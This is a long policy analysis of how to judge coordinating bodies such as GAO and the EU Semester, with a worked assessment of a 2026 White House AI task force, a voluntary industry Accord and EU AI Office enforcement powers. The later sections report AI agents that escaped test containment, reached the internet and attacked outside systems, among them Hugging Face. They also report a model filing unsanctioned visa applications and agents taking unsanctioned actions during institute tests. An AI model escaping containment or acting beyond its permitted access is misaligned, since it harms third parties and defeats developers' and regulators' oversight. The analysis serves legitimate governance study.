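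The Commission grades each country's progress as none, limited, some, substantial or full. In 2020 the European Court of Auditors, the EU's audit body, reviewed the grades for recommendations made from 2011 to 2018. Governments had made full or substantial progress on 26 percent, some progress on 44 percent, and limited or no progress on 30 percent.

The dispute is about recommendations rated "some progress". The Commission used to report that governments had made at least some progress on more than two thirds of the recommendations. The auditors called implementation weak because governments had fully or substantially carried out only about a quarter. Both figures are accurate. A government can earn "some progress" with measures that deal with part of a recommendation and leave a fair amount of work to do, which GAO would score as a failure. The auditors' figure is the better guide for a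 coordinating body that wants finished reforms, while the Commission's is more useful for learning whether governments are ignoring the advice altogether.

The assessor's own interests also matter. The Commission drafts the recommendations and then judges whether governments followed them, so it has some interest in finding that they did. Two committees, EMCO and SPC, separately examine progress on employment and social policy, but their members are officials of the governments under review.

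Neither score shows what the recommendations achieved. Since 2021 governments have been able to get money from a large EU recovery fund by carrying out agreed reforms, many of which matched earlier recommendations. The European Commission credits the fund with boosting reform. The fund should make its last payments at the end of 2026, so grades over the next few years will give a rough idea of how much compliance depended on the money.

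Some recommendations also have binding rules behind them. The European Commission's *Questions and answers on the 2026 European Semester Spring Package* (2026) proposes opening an excessive deficit procedure against Bulgaria, which can eventually lead to fines for a country that uses the euro. Most advice on, say, schools or pensions carries no comparable penalty. An evaluator should score the two kinds separately, since averaging them would overstate how much advice alone can influence a government.

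### Four traps

A body can raise its acceptance rate by choosing easy recommendations. GAO reported making 1,173 new recommendations in fiscal year 2026, down from 1,833 the year before. If a body made such a cut by dropping difficult recommendations, its rate would rise even if recipients behaved as before. Nothing suggests that GAO did this, and under its five-year rule the effect would not appear in its rate until 2031.

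The Department of Homeland Security had implemented 86 percent of GAO's five-year-old recommendations, according to ExecutiveGov, but it implemented only 5 of 39 priority recommendations in a little over a year, according to GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026). These figures don't establish that the department favors easy recommendations, because GAO builds the priority list from recommendations that agencies have not yet implemented. A fair test would follow one year's important and minor recommendations from the day GAO issued them.

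Bodies and recipients also assess their own performance. For its fifth anniversary in April 2010, the DNI's office issued a fact sheet of its successes, which the Congressional Research Service summarised. One was confirming the purpose of a secret Iranian uranium plant. The intelligence agencies achieved that, and the fact sheet was no evidence that they would have failed without the office. Recipients, too, have an incentive to make their results look good, as the British hospitals that kept patients waiting in ambulances showed.

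Even careful bodies sometimes measure their own performance badly. GAO reported that 98 percent of congressional staff who answered its survey in fiscal year 2025 thought its work had arrived on time, but only about 2 percent of the people it asked had replied.

The third mistake is crediting the body with the effects of a disaster. Several commissions had proposed a post like the DNI's before 2001, but Congress created it only after the September 11 attacks. Officers who had lived through the attacks had reason to share more information even without the new office.

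Something similar happened after January 29, 2025, when an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington, killing 67 people. The NTSB issued urgent recommendations that March, and it says the Secretary of Transportation acted on them immediately. The Board issued 50 more when it finished its investigation in January 2026. Six months later, its chair was still calling for action on those that remained open (Homendy, 2026, *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations*). The urgent recommendations were fewer and simpler, which partly explains the difference, but the public was also watching much more closely in March 2025.

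Governments tend to create or strengthen a body after an unusually bad year, and the next year is usually better whatever they do. If an industry averages ten serious accidents a year and has eighteen in the year before the body is created, a fall to eleven the next year is not evidence that the body worked. The evaluator should compare the new figure with the average of many earlier years.

The fourth trap is counting prevented harms, which nobody can observe. GAO's largest financial benefit for fiscal year 2025 was $16.6 billion, more than a quarter of the year's total. It came from the Small Business Administration, which tightened its checks on pandemic loans after GAO's advice and then declined that amount in ineligible or fraudulent applications. GAO's rules for such claims are fairly strict. Staff must document a link between GAO's work and the benefit, and they generally rely on outside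 estimates. But the link shows only that the agency acted on the advice. The agency might have tightened its checks anyway under pressure from others, and some ineligible borrowers would have repaid their loans.

Claims about influence on legislation are even less certain. GAO lists among its impacts a 2025 law that limits how states tax health care providers to help pay for Medicaid, which budget analysts expect to save $191 billion over ten years. GAO's analysis may well have shaped the wording, but the majority in Congress was also looking for savings to offset large tax cuts and might have passed the limits without that analysis.

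An evaluator can test a claim of prevention against past events, as the NTSB did when it listed crashes that positive train control would have stopped. This is harder for terrorist plots. The DNI's fact sheet credited cooperation among agencies with disrupting several threats, but outsiders could not check the cases. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that ordinary citizens, not officials, had stopped some threats at the last minute.

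### The DNI's office since 2010

In June 2010 the Congressional Research Service wrote that nobody had systematically evaluated how the DNI's office functions internally. Nobody appears to have published such an evaluation since, and evaluating the office's effect on the agencies would be an even larger task.

GAO's audits come closest to judging whether the Office of the Director of National Intelligence has made a difference. GAO's *Director of National Intelligence* reports that the office had implemented 76 (55 percent) of the 139 recommendations it received from July 2011 to September 2026. Another 57 remained open, and GAO had closed six for other reasons. On the five-year measure that GAO reported in January 2026, the office scored 48 percent, compared with 77 percent for the government as a whole.

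GAO's yearly scores for the office vary widely. The office scored 7 percent for fiscal years 2018 to 2022 and 56 percent for 2019 to 2023, probably because each period contains so few recommendations that one batch can determine the score. The long-run 55 percent is a safer figure to quote.

But these scores mainly measure how well the office follows the recommendations of its auditor, GAO. An office could follow all of them and have no influence on the NSA or the CIA, or it could neglect its paperwork and be very influential.

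Evaluators with security clearances could still study that influence. They could take a random sample of intelligence reports from 2004, 2010 and 2026 and count how many drew on data from more than one agency. If the number rose, better computers would account for part of the increase. Evaluators could roughly estimate how much by comparing the results with those of an allied country that bought similar technology without creating a similar post.

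### Questions for any coordinating body

1. Which organisations should do what differently, and by when?
2. Who measured the starting point, and did anyone outside check the figures?
3. Which few recommendations carry most of the benefit, and did somebody choose them before the replies came in?
4. Who decides that a recipient has complied, and does that person look at anything besides the recipient's own account?
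5. How many recommendations have been open for more than five years, and with whom?
6. What was each recipient already planning to do?
7. Which similar organisations did the body not reach, or reach only later, and how did they do?
8. What else changed at the same time, such as money, technology, a new law or a disaster?
9. What evidence would convince the body's own leaders that it had failed?

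## A worked assessment: the White House AI task force and the 2026 Accord

The White House AI task force is a good test case for these questions because it is only two months old. There is still time to record what the companies are doing before its deadlines arrive, which will help show later whether it made a difference. The assessment has to start in June 2026 because the government was dealing with the same companies well before the task force existed.

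### The June order and the export-control episode

In January 2025 Trump told officials to end his predecessor's measures on advanced AI models. He partly changed course on June 2, 2026, with an order on "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security", which EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026) summarises. The order called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release, and it expressly did not create a licensing requirement.

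An earlier draft asked for 90 days. Trump put off signing it after industry and David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House AI adviser, objected, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026). Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) emphasized the shorter window. Klare's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (2026) still interpreted the order and a national security memorandum from the same week as signs of a more cautious and custodial stance.

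The administration has not published the framework. On September 9 a group of advocates asked the President to release it and objected to a confidential process that gives the government priority access to models (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). In November The Information reported that officials were refusing to release information about it (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). The reviews have gone ahead anyway. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department manages them and had reviewed top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google by early October.

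On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. They became available again on July 1. OpenAI initially limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), published by the legal publication Lawfare, covers both cases and concludes that the government now has a licensing system in practice.

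Export-control law lets the department require a licence before a company sends certain goods, software or technology abroad, or shares them with foreign nationals. It was not written for safety reviews of new models. But a developer with customers in many countries may find it easier to withdraw a model altogether than to check who each user is, so the power can work much like a ban.

A power like this can lead companies to cooperate with a voluntary scheme even if nobody mentions it. Suppose a model earns its developer $20 million a day, and letting officials test it before release would cost $40 million in staff time and delay. A 19-day withdrawal, as long as Anthropic's, would cost $380 million. If testing removes the risk of a withdrawal, the developer is better off agreeing when it thinks that risk is above 40/380, or about 11 percent. The government could leave the power unused for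 years and still get cooperation, as long as companies remembered June 2026.

The calculation changes if cooperation does little to protect the company. Say the chance of a withdrawal is 20 percent for a developer that refuses testing and 15 percent for one that agrees. Agreeing then has an expected saving of only 5 percent of $380 million, or $19 million, which is less than agreeing costs. The threat works only if companies know what will keep them safe, which is hard when the framework is secret. Some will probably be more careful than the government wants, while guessing at what to be careful about.

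Whether this amounts to licensing depends mostly on what developers now believe. No published rule forbids releasing a model without permission, and one forced withdrawal and one agreed limit are weak evidence of an unwritten one. OpenAI may also have had its own reasons to be careful. But if all the leading developers now clear their best models with the Commerce Department for fear of being treated as Anthropic was, they bear most of the burden of a licence with few of the usual protections, such as published criteria and a deadline for the decision. Developers should therefore want the framework published as much as the advocates do.

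In a securities filing, Anthropic warned investors that government bodies might single it out for its political engagement, with investigations, licensing restrictions or visa actions against its staff (Rahman 2026, *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be 'Targeted' Under Trump*). Lawyers list almost every conceivable risk in such filings, so the warning is not a forecast, but it does show that the company's lawyers think government pressure can come through means other than ordinary rules.

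The task force had no part in the withdrawal, which happened almost four months before Trump created it. It still benefits from people remembering the withdrawal, so an evaluator should not credit it with caution that the Commerce Department had already caused.

### What the six companies signed

On September 29 Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's SpaceX signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It commits each company to four layers of controls and audits. Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary* reproduces nearly all of the wording.

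| Layer | What the company promises | What the text leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | To monitor its models' abilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and use, in areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and to keep them from hacking | How much monitoring is enough, and which findings should stop a release |
| Internal team | To check that the controls work and fix any problems | Whether the team can delay a release |
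| External auditor or evaluator | To have an outsider assess whether the controls work as intended | The auditor's access, method and deadline, and who chooses the auditor |
| Board committee | To have independent directors oversee the work, receive the reports and make sure that problems get fixed | What happens if the directors and the managers disagree |

Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that there is no common, government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. A bigger weakness is that the auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what it intends. A developer that plans to test its models for two hours before release, and does so every time, could pass even if the models need much more testing.

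Under the Accord, the auditor's report goes to the board committee, and no regulator, insurer or customer has a right to see it. The nuclear industry's confidential plant ratings get much of their force from having an outside reader, which this report lacks. Sending it to independent directors is better than sending it to nobody, particularly if managers had been keeping bad news from them. But directors owe their duties mainly to the company, and a dangerous model could mostly harm people who own no shares in the company.

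The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. Demanding standards could fill the gap in the auditor's task. But Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) warns that such meetings may raise antitrust concerns. Plaintiffs have already sued developers over alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. Company lawyers therefore have a reason to keep any shared standard general, as do managers who would rather not pay to meet a demanding one.

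The Accord's commitments are not legally binding, though Trump called them "morally binding". The signatories accepted only that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Duball took the Accord to mean that the United States would stick to self-regulation (*White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Scores for 2024 showed that companies kept earlier White House pledges unevenly.

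### What the task force can use

Trump announced the task force on October 4. Clayton's three vice chairs are Federal Trade Commission (FTC) head Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon chief technology officer Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and to Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are also members. The task force must give the President a report after 120 days, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. The report should cover AI risks, civil liberties, standards for advanced models, and the possible harm from too much regulation.

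The task force's most useful legal powers belong to the agencies its members run. Clayton told CNBC that the FTC or the Justice Department would deal with any wrongdoing (CNA, *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*), and Ferguson leads a committee on law enforcement. *The national intelligence chief steering AI* (Gold, 2026) likewise describes a focus on using current law to get companies to behave responsibly.

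The FTC can sue companies that deceive their customers, and has done so when firms broke their published privacy promises, so a voluntary pledge could become partly enforceable. A signatory that falsely told customers it had hired a safety auditor would take a real legal risk. The FTC would find it much harder to act against a signatory that promised "robust" controls and built weak ones, because it would have to show what customers understood by "robust". The President can now dismiss FTC commissioners at will, so a case against a signatory would probably need at least his tacit approval.

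The other leaders' powers are less useful here. Clayton's statutory powers as Director of National Intelligence (DNI) concern intelligence agencies and their money, and Kupor's office manages federal employees. Michael's department buys AI and could in principle make a good audit a condition of a contract, though the task force has announced no such requirement. None of the four runs the Commerce Department, which handles the model reviews and the export controls. To use the strongest power the government has shown so far, they would have to persuade a colleague or the President.

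The task force's first attempt to use its influence concerned incident reporting. On October 8 Anthropic told the State Department that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through a public web form, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them and found no breach of its systems. The next day Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, reported that the task force had responded by demanding that companies across the industry disclose and fix such incidents, which it described as a national security obligation and not a voluntary step. Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*, noted that the task force's statement named no enforcement mechanism or penalties.

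"Mandate" was therefore too strong a word. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, saw a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over AI firms, which is probably fairer. The charter that the task force adopted six days later proposes examining whether laboratories should have a legal duty to report breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to get around their safeguards. MeriTalk (2026) reported that on October 17 Clayton cited the visa case as a reason to consider mandatory reporting. Both the proposal and his remark imply that laboratories did not already have such a duty.

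A reporting channel could help even if companies have no legal duty to use it. Stan describes Michael's assignment as building a system that gives the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways of tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards). A company that reports a small incident promptly may avoid a worse dispute later, but one that expects punishment will be tempted to define "incident" narrowly. In aviation and nuclear power, inspectors can find incidents that operators failed to report. Nobody has announced plans to look for unreported incidents at AI companies.

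Access to the President was the most important source of influence for earlier coordinators. This task force has that access, but so do the companies. Their leaders sat around a table with Trump when they signed the Accord, and industry objections had already helped cut the June order's window from 90 days to 30. A developer that appeals to Trump is appealing to a politician who wants American companies to win and who has told the task force that innovation cannot be bottlenecked.

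The administration is also divided. According to Curi, Wiles and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent have worked behind the scenes for some oversight, while Sacks and Michael are wary of anything that might slow development or reduce competition. Michael is now designing the reporting system, and Sacks leads the study of AI risks that the task force commissioned from the President's science advisers. Critics will call the study predictable if it recommends no binding rules, but a recommendation for such rules would be hard to dismiss as the work of people who like regulation.

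The task force may not last long enough to follow up on the companies' promises. According to the White House account that CNA summarised, its members established it for 120 days. They adopted the charter on October 15, so counting from then, the period ends on February 12, 2027. Trump can extend it, but he has not named anyone to check the promises after that date. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) adds that the task force will now communicate with the signatories through their industry association, the Frontier Model Forum. That saves time, though an association has little reason to tell the government which of its members is falling behind.

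### The argument over self-policing

Kupor mainly argues that nobody knows enough yet to write good rules. He told Curi that the worst thing would be to assume "a static set of knowledge" and base regulations on it that have unintended consequences. Trump says more regulation would hinder the United States in its competition with China, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. Clayton wants companies to speak candidly with the government while they keep developing, and companies are more likely to be candid if they don't expect their answers to be used in enforcement.

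The Accord also has the advantage of speed. The companies are due to hire auditors about three months after signing. The FRONTIER Act, a bill with many of the same elements, was still before Congress when Crowell & Moring wrote in October.

Kupor's point about static knowledge is a good argument against writing detailed technical tests into law, since any list of dangerous abilities would soon be out of date. It is a much weaker argument against requiring developers to report incidents or admit auditors, because those duties do not depend on how a particular model works. Train operators and banks have had similar duties through large changes in technology.

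Kupor and other officials also argue that audits and direct reports to boards have severe implications under securities law, which could rival traditional government oversight. The legal risk would probably come from false statements to investors. If an auditor reports to independent directors that a company's controls are failing, and the company then tells investors that its controls work well, it has made a false statement and its own files contain the proof. Shareholders and the Securities and Exchange Commission can then sue.

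This could make managers take an auditor seriously. But securities law protects investors from being misled, so a company can satisfy it by disclosing a danger without reducing it. For example, a company could admit in a filing that its model might help someone make a weapon, without doing anything to protect the potential victims. The mechanism also gives managers a reason to prefer an auditor who writes vague reports. It would work better if somebody other than management chose the auditor.

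Critics complain about durability and enforcement. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, told CNN that the task force had no lasting strategy backed by congressional authorization. Representative Josh Gottheimer, also a Democrat, asked whether it would produce concrete protections or serve as public relations. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the Accord's terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves.

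Trahan is right that a new President, or this one after a change of mood, could end the task force at once. But that does not show that the Accord is worse than having nothing while Congress debates. It would be worse if the signatures persuaded Congress that the problem was already being handled, an effect trade associations have sometimes hoped their own codes would have. An evaluator could check whether opponents of the FRONTIER Act cite the Accord as a reason to vote against it.

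The administration argues that companies will police themselves because the law and the market already give them reason to, yet one of its departments forced a company to withdraw two models. If the companies behave well over the next few months, either those incentives or the fear of similar government action could explain it.

### What an evaluator can say in December 2026

So far the task force has mostly adopted a charter, set up committees, commissioned a study and held meetings. Its best result is the set of dates it agreed with the six signatories on December 3. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's description of the Accord as "nonbinding", and the dates did not change that. The September text had promised four layers without saying when, so the dates give evaluators something new to check.

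The White House statement, as quoted by CNA (2026), uses its weakest verb for board review, the only step in which somebody would compare what a company did with what it promised. The companies "agreed to" form a team and hire an auditor, and they "committed to" having minimum standards, but they only "will aim to" have a board committee meet.

Nobody has published a baseline, though one would be simple to make before December 31 by recording whether each company already has a safety team, an outside evaluator who sees internal data, and a board committee that receives safety reports. Crowell & Moring notes that many developers already have internal safety teams, so the promise to form one may change very little. Anthropic had also given the outside evaluator METR extensive access to internal data before the December meeting. If Anthropic names METR as its auditor, that may add little to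 what it was already doing.

The visa case provides a baseline for how quickly companies report incidents. The government heard about the May application more than four months after the model submitted it, and about the August ones after more than five weeks. If companies now report similar incidents within days, that would be a sign of change. A fair measure would start from the day the company noticed the incident, since it could not have reported it earlier. It should also include incidents that officials or journalists found first.

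An evaluator can learn little about the task force's influence from Anthropic's own report, because Anthropic contacted the State Department before the industry-wide demand went out. Clayton says the government immediately told Anthropic to help the affected organisations patch their systems and to prevent a repeat. Anthropic had told the task force that the activity had stopped. An evaluator could ask the affected organisations whether the instruction got them more help than they would otherwise have received.

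An evaluator should also decide now which promises matter most. Five promises have dates, and an evaluator could give 40 points out of 100 to the external auditor, 30 to the minimum standards, 15 to the board review, 10 to announcing a roadmap and 5 to the internal team. These weights are a judgement, and others could defend different ones. Suppose five of the six companies do everything except hire an auditor, and the sixth keeps all five promises. The White House could truthfully announce that the companies had kept 25 of 30 promises, or 83 percent, but the weighted score would be 67 percent.

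Microsoft and Amazon develop AI models but did not sign the Accord, so they offer a comparison. If they too have outside auditors and board reviews by February, the Accord probably wasn't the reason the signatories do. If they have neither, that is some evidence that the Accord had an effect, though companies that refused to sign may differ in other ways, and two companies are too few to separate its effect from chance.

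Several other pressures arrived at about the same time. Illinois now requires safety audits, and California has created a process for validating AI auditors, according to Crowell & Moring. Private plaintiffs, state attorneys general and congressional committees are investigating the companies. AI was also a volatile issue in the November midterm elections. A developer that hires an auditor in December may be preparing to comply with the Illinois requirement, and one way to check is whether the contract covers only what state law requires.

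### What the next dates will show

An evaluator has several chances to look for evidence by mid-February, given the commitments reported in Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, and the task force's deadline.

| Date | What is due | Evidence that would mean something | What will still be unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | An internal team and an external auditor | The auditor's name, who pays, and what the auditor may see | Whether the auditor finds anything, since the audits have no completion date |
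| December 31, 2026 | A roadmap and timeline for technical controls | Specific tests with dates attached | Whether the company will follow it |
| January 31, 2027 | Minimum internal standards for those controls | A written result that would stop or delay a release | Whether anyone applies the standard when a release is at stake |
| January 31, 2027 | A board committee meeting on compliance, which the companies "will aim" to hold | Confirmation that the auditor spoke to the directors without managers present | What the directors decided |
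| February 12, 2027 | The task force's report | A recommendation on mandatory reporting, and a named official to take over | Whether Trump accepts it |

A company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract on December 31 with an auditor who starts work in June. The most useful thing the task force could add before the deadline is a completion date for the first audits. It could ask for one without a new law, and a company that refused would have to tell Clayton.

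The January standards may be more informative than the auditors' names, because a standard that no current model could fail will be easy to spot. Faisal notes that nobody has defined the "critical areas" the controls will monitor, and that the companies have no deadline for fully implementing them. Six private documents that use the same general phrases would suggest that lawyers wrote them. If one company publishes a limit that would have delayed one of its own past releases, it will have accepted a real constraint, and the others will have to explain why they did not.

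The report is due only twelve days after the January deadline. It will be able to show whether companies have hired auditors and written standards, but almost certainly not whether either has made a model safer. Because the task force will be judging its own project, it should state in advance what would count as failure. That could reasonably include a signatory with no auditor by the end of January, an auditor without access to unreleased models, or a serious incident that the government learned about from the press. As of December 6, the task force had not published any such criteria.

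## Choosing between a coordinating body and a direct regulator for AI developers

If an AI company refuses a request from the White House task force, the task force has to find another agency that can act, whereas a direct regulator can act itself. One incident helps compare the two, because several kinds of body have since had to deal with it.

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some of their safeguards reduced. About 1,200 AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) found a way to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) reports that they reached the open internet and that 700 of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Anthropic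 disclosed that Claude had also got online during testing and attacked three organisations, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*.

The strongest regulator of these companies is the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the EU's AI Act against the makers of general-purpose models. California and New York have passed laws with penalties, but neither state can order a developer to withdraw a model. Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, both government bodies, test models with the developers' consent.

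| Power | White House task force | British and US testing institutes | California and New York laws | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Get information | Can ask | By agreement | Developers must report serious incidents | Can demand it, with fines for refusal |
| Test models | No | By agreement | No | Can demand access |
| Set rules | Can negotiate standards | Can publish methods | In the statutes | In the AI Act, with a voluntary code for the details |
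| Penalise | Must persuade another agency | No | Attorney general can sue | Up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover |
| Stop a release | Must persuade another agency | No | No | Yes, for models on the EU market |

### Getting information

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours. California's office must summarize the reports each year, but neither statute specifies what the receiving office must do about the danger a report describes.

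*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison that found other gaps in California's law. Developers need not report near misses, and nobody adds up related incidents that are each too small to report. In ten test runs, Britain's institute recorded nineteen cases of agents taking unsanctioned action against real systems or people. If each had been slightly too minor to report, a law like California's would have produced no reports.

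The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on August 2, 2026. Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, a developer must supply the documents and information the Commission requests by a set date. The office sent its first requests on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Some covered security, outside testing and the monitoring of models after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had stayed out of informal talks with the office, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. These companies are a good test of what legal force adds, because the informal approach had already failed with them.

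In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents, and in early November it sent more questions. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, said both companies had reported incidents as the law requires. But ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that she admitted the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing.

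A duty to report brings in only what a company has noticed. Regulators can partly make up for this by requiring companies to monitor their models, as the AI Act does, and by taking reports from others. The AI Office has opened confidential channels for whistleblowers and for businesses that build on other companies' models, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). A coordinating body could open similar channels, but employees would probably want legal protection before using them, which requires a statute.

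### Testing models

The US testing arrangement depends on voluntary agreements that Anthropic and OpenAI signed with the government in August 2024. Perez reports that the agreements survived the institute's reorganisation in 2025, and that Microsoft, Google and xAI had also given it early access by May 2026. The government's request to hold back GPT-5.6 was likewise non-binding, and OpenAI complied under protest.

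Other countries are building the same kind of institution. Schwab and colleagues examined the rules on general-purpose AI in twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, that have no frontier developer. Sixteen had provisions in at least three of four areas: assessing risks, evaluating models, banning some uses and reporting incidents. Only 22 percent of the provisions were in binding law. Almost none of the evaluation bodies had the power to act on their findings, and no jurisdiction outside the EU required model developers to submit to evaluation.

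This is partly a choice and partly a matter of position, since most of these governments would struggle to give orders to companies based in California. The study is a working paper about legal texts, so it cannot show how much influence the evaluators have in practice. An institute without powers may still persuade a developer to fix a flaw before release, and the developer has little reason to publicise the fix. But the institute cannot require the fix, and if the developer disagrees with its findings, the release goes ahead unless somebody else steps in.

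The AI Office can demand far more access than any institute has by right. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows the Office to evaluate a model when a company's documents are not enough, or to investigate a risk to the EU as a whole, and to appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), access can include model weights, hosting infrastructure and anything the developer's own employees can see. The Commission can also require a developer to switch off logs that would reveal what the evaluators tested.

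Under the same regulation, the Commission checks whether an expert has had contracts with the developer in the previous twelve months. The White House Accord leaves the choice of auditor open. The European rule could exclude some of the best evaluators, because few people have examined frontier models without first working with the companies that make them.

It is less clear whether the AI Office can use this access well. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the unit responsible for the riskiest models as small and cites a recommendation that the office have at least 160 staff supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The Commission is building its own secure testing environments, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Those need care too, since the nineteen British cases happened during a public institute's own tests.

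### Setting the rules

Europe's regulator depends on cooperation more than one would expect from its powers. The AI Act sets general duties, and a voluntary code of practice fills in the details. Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed the code, but Meta had not as of May 2026. Companies have a reason to sign. Christoph notes that the Commission promised signatories more trust and told the others to expect more requests for information.

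Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, worry that the industry's part in writing codes and standards could weaken the limits on agents. They also think the Act suits conventional AI better than agents, because it assumes that a system's risks stay fairly stable after release. Both criticisms are reasonable, but voluntary guidance has its own weakness. Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, point out that it can explain a practice in more detail than a statute and still carry no penalty for ignoring it. A short binding duty supported by a detailed code at least lets officials update the code without amending the law.

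In 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus, which took effect on July 27. The amendments postponed the rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, to December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products to August 2028. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities. The amendments did not postpone the Commission's power to fine model developers, and they added some new prohibitions. They also gave the AI Office more to supervise, including systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model.

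### Fines

The European Commission's *Article 101* caps fines for model developers at 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same cap applies to breaking the rules, misleading the Commission, refusing it access and ignoring a measure it has requested. California caps penalties at $1 million per violation.

Suppose a developer with a turnover of €10 billion can earn an extra €120 million by skipping a safety test and releasing a model six weeks early. The maximum European fine is €300 million, so the developer would expect to lose money by skipping the test if it thought the chance of that fine was above 40 percent. If the Commission usually imposed a tenth of the maximum, the fine would be €30 million, and skipping the test would be profitable even if the developer were certain to be caught. A California court would have to find well over a hundred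 violations to cancel the gain.

A bill that Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced in September 2026 would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department and set fines of up to $250,000 per violation per day (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*). A single violation lasting six weeks would cost up to $10.5 million. A flat daily fine would deter a start-up much more than it would a large developer, which is the wrong way round if large developers have the most dangerous models.

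The AI Office has not fined anyone yet, but the Commission has fined technology companies under other laws. In July 2026, it fined Google a total of €890 million under its competition rules for digital platforms. Under its law on online platforms, it opened proceedings within months but issued no fines in the first year. If the AI Office works at the same pace, a developer that broke the rules in September 2026 may not pay a fine before 2028.

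### Stopping a release

Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission "may request" that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Requests have little force under most coordinating bodies' mandates, but a developer that refuses this one can be fined 3 percent of its turnover, which makes the request close to an order.

The July regulation lets the Commission keep a model off the market even before it opens proceedings, if it finds an apparent breach and an urgent risk of serious damage. A developer might challenge this power in court, because the articles of the Act that the regulation cites as its basis are about arrangements for evaluations and procedures for fines.

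The larger gap is that the AI Act mainly covers models on the market, and the models in the summer's incidents were still in testing. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers them. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official replied that the Act does not apply during testing, but does once a model escapes and affects the EU market. On that reading, the regulator can use its powers under the Act only after containment has failed. Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January, and that officials might treat the incidents as failures of risk assessment. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests for information.

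No American law specifically gives the government power to stop an AI model. Perez notes that the state laws require reports and assessments but give nobody authority to halt a system. Perez also notes that the government never published the export-control directive it used against Anthropic in June. Anthropic objected to the directive but accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process "grounded in technical facts".

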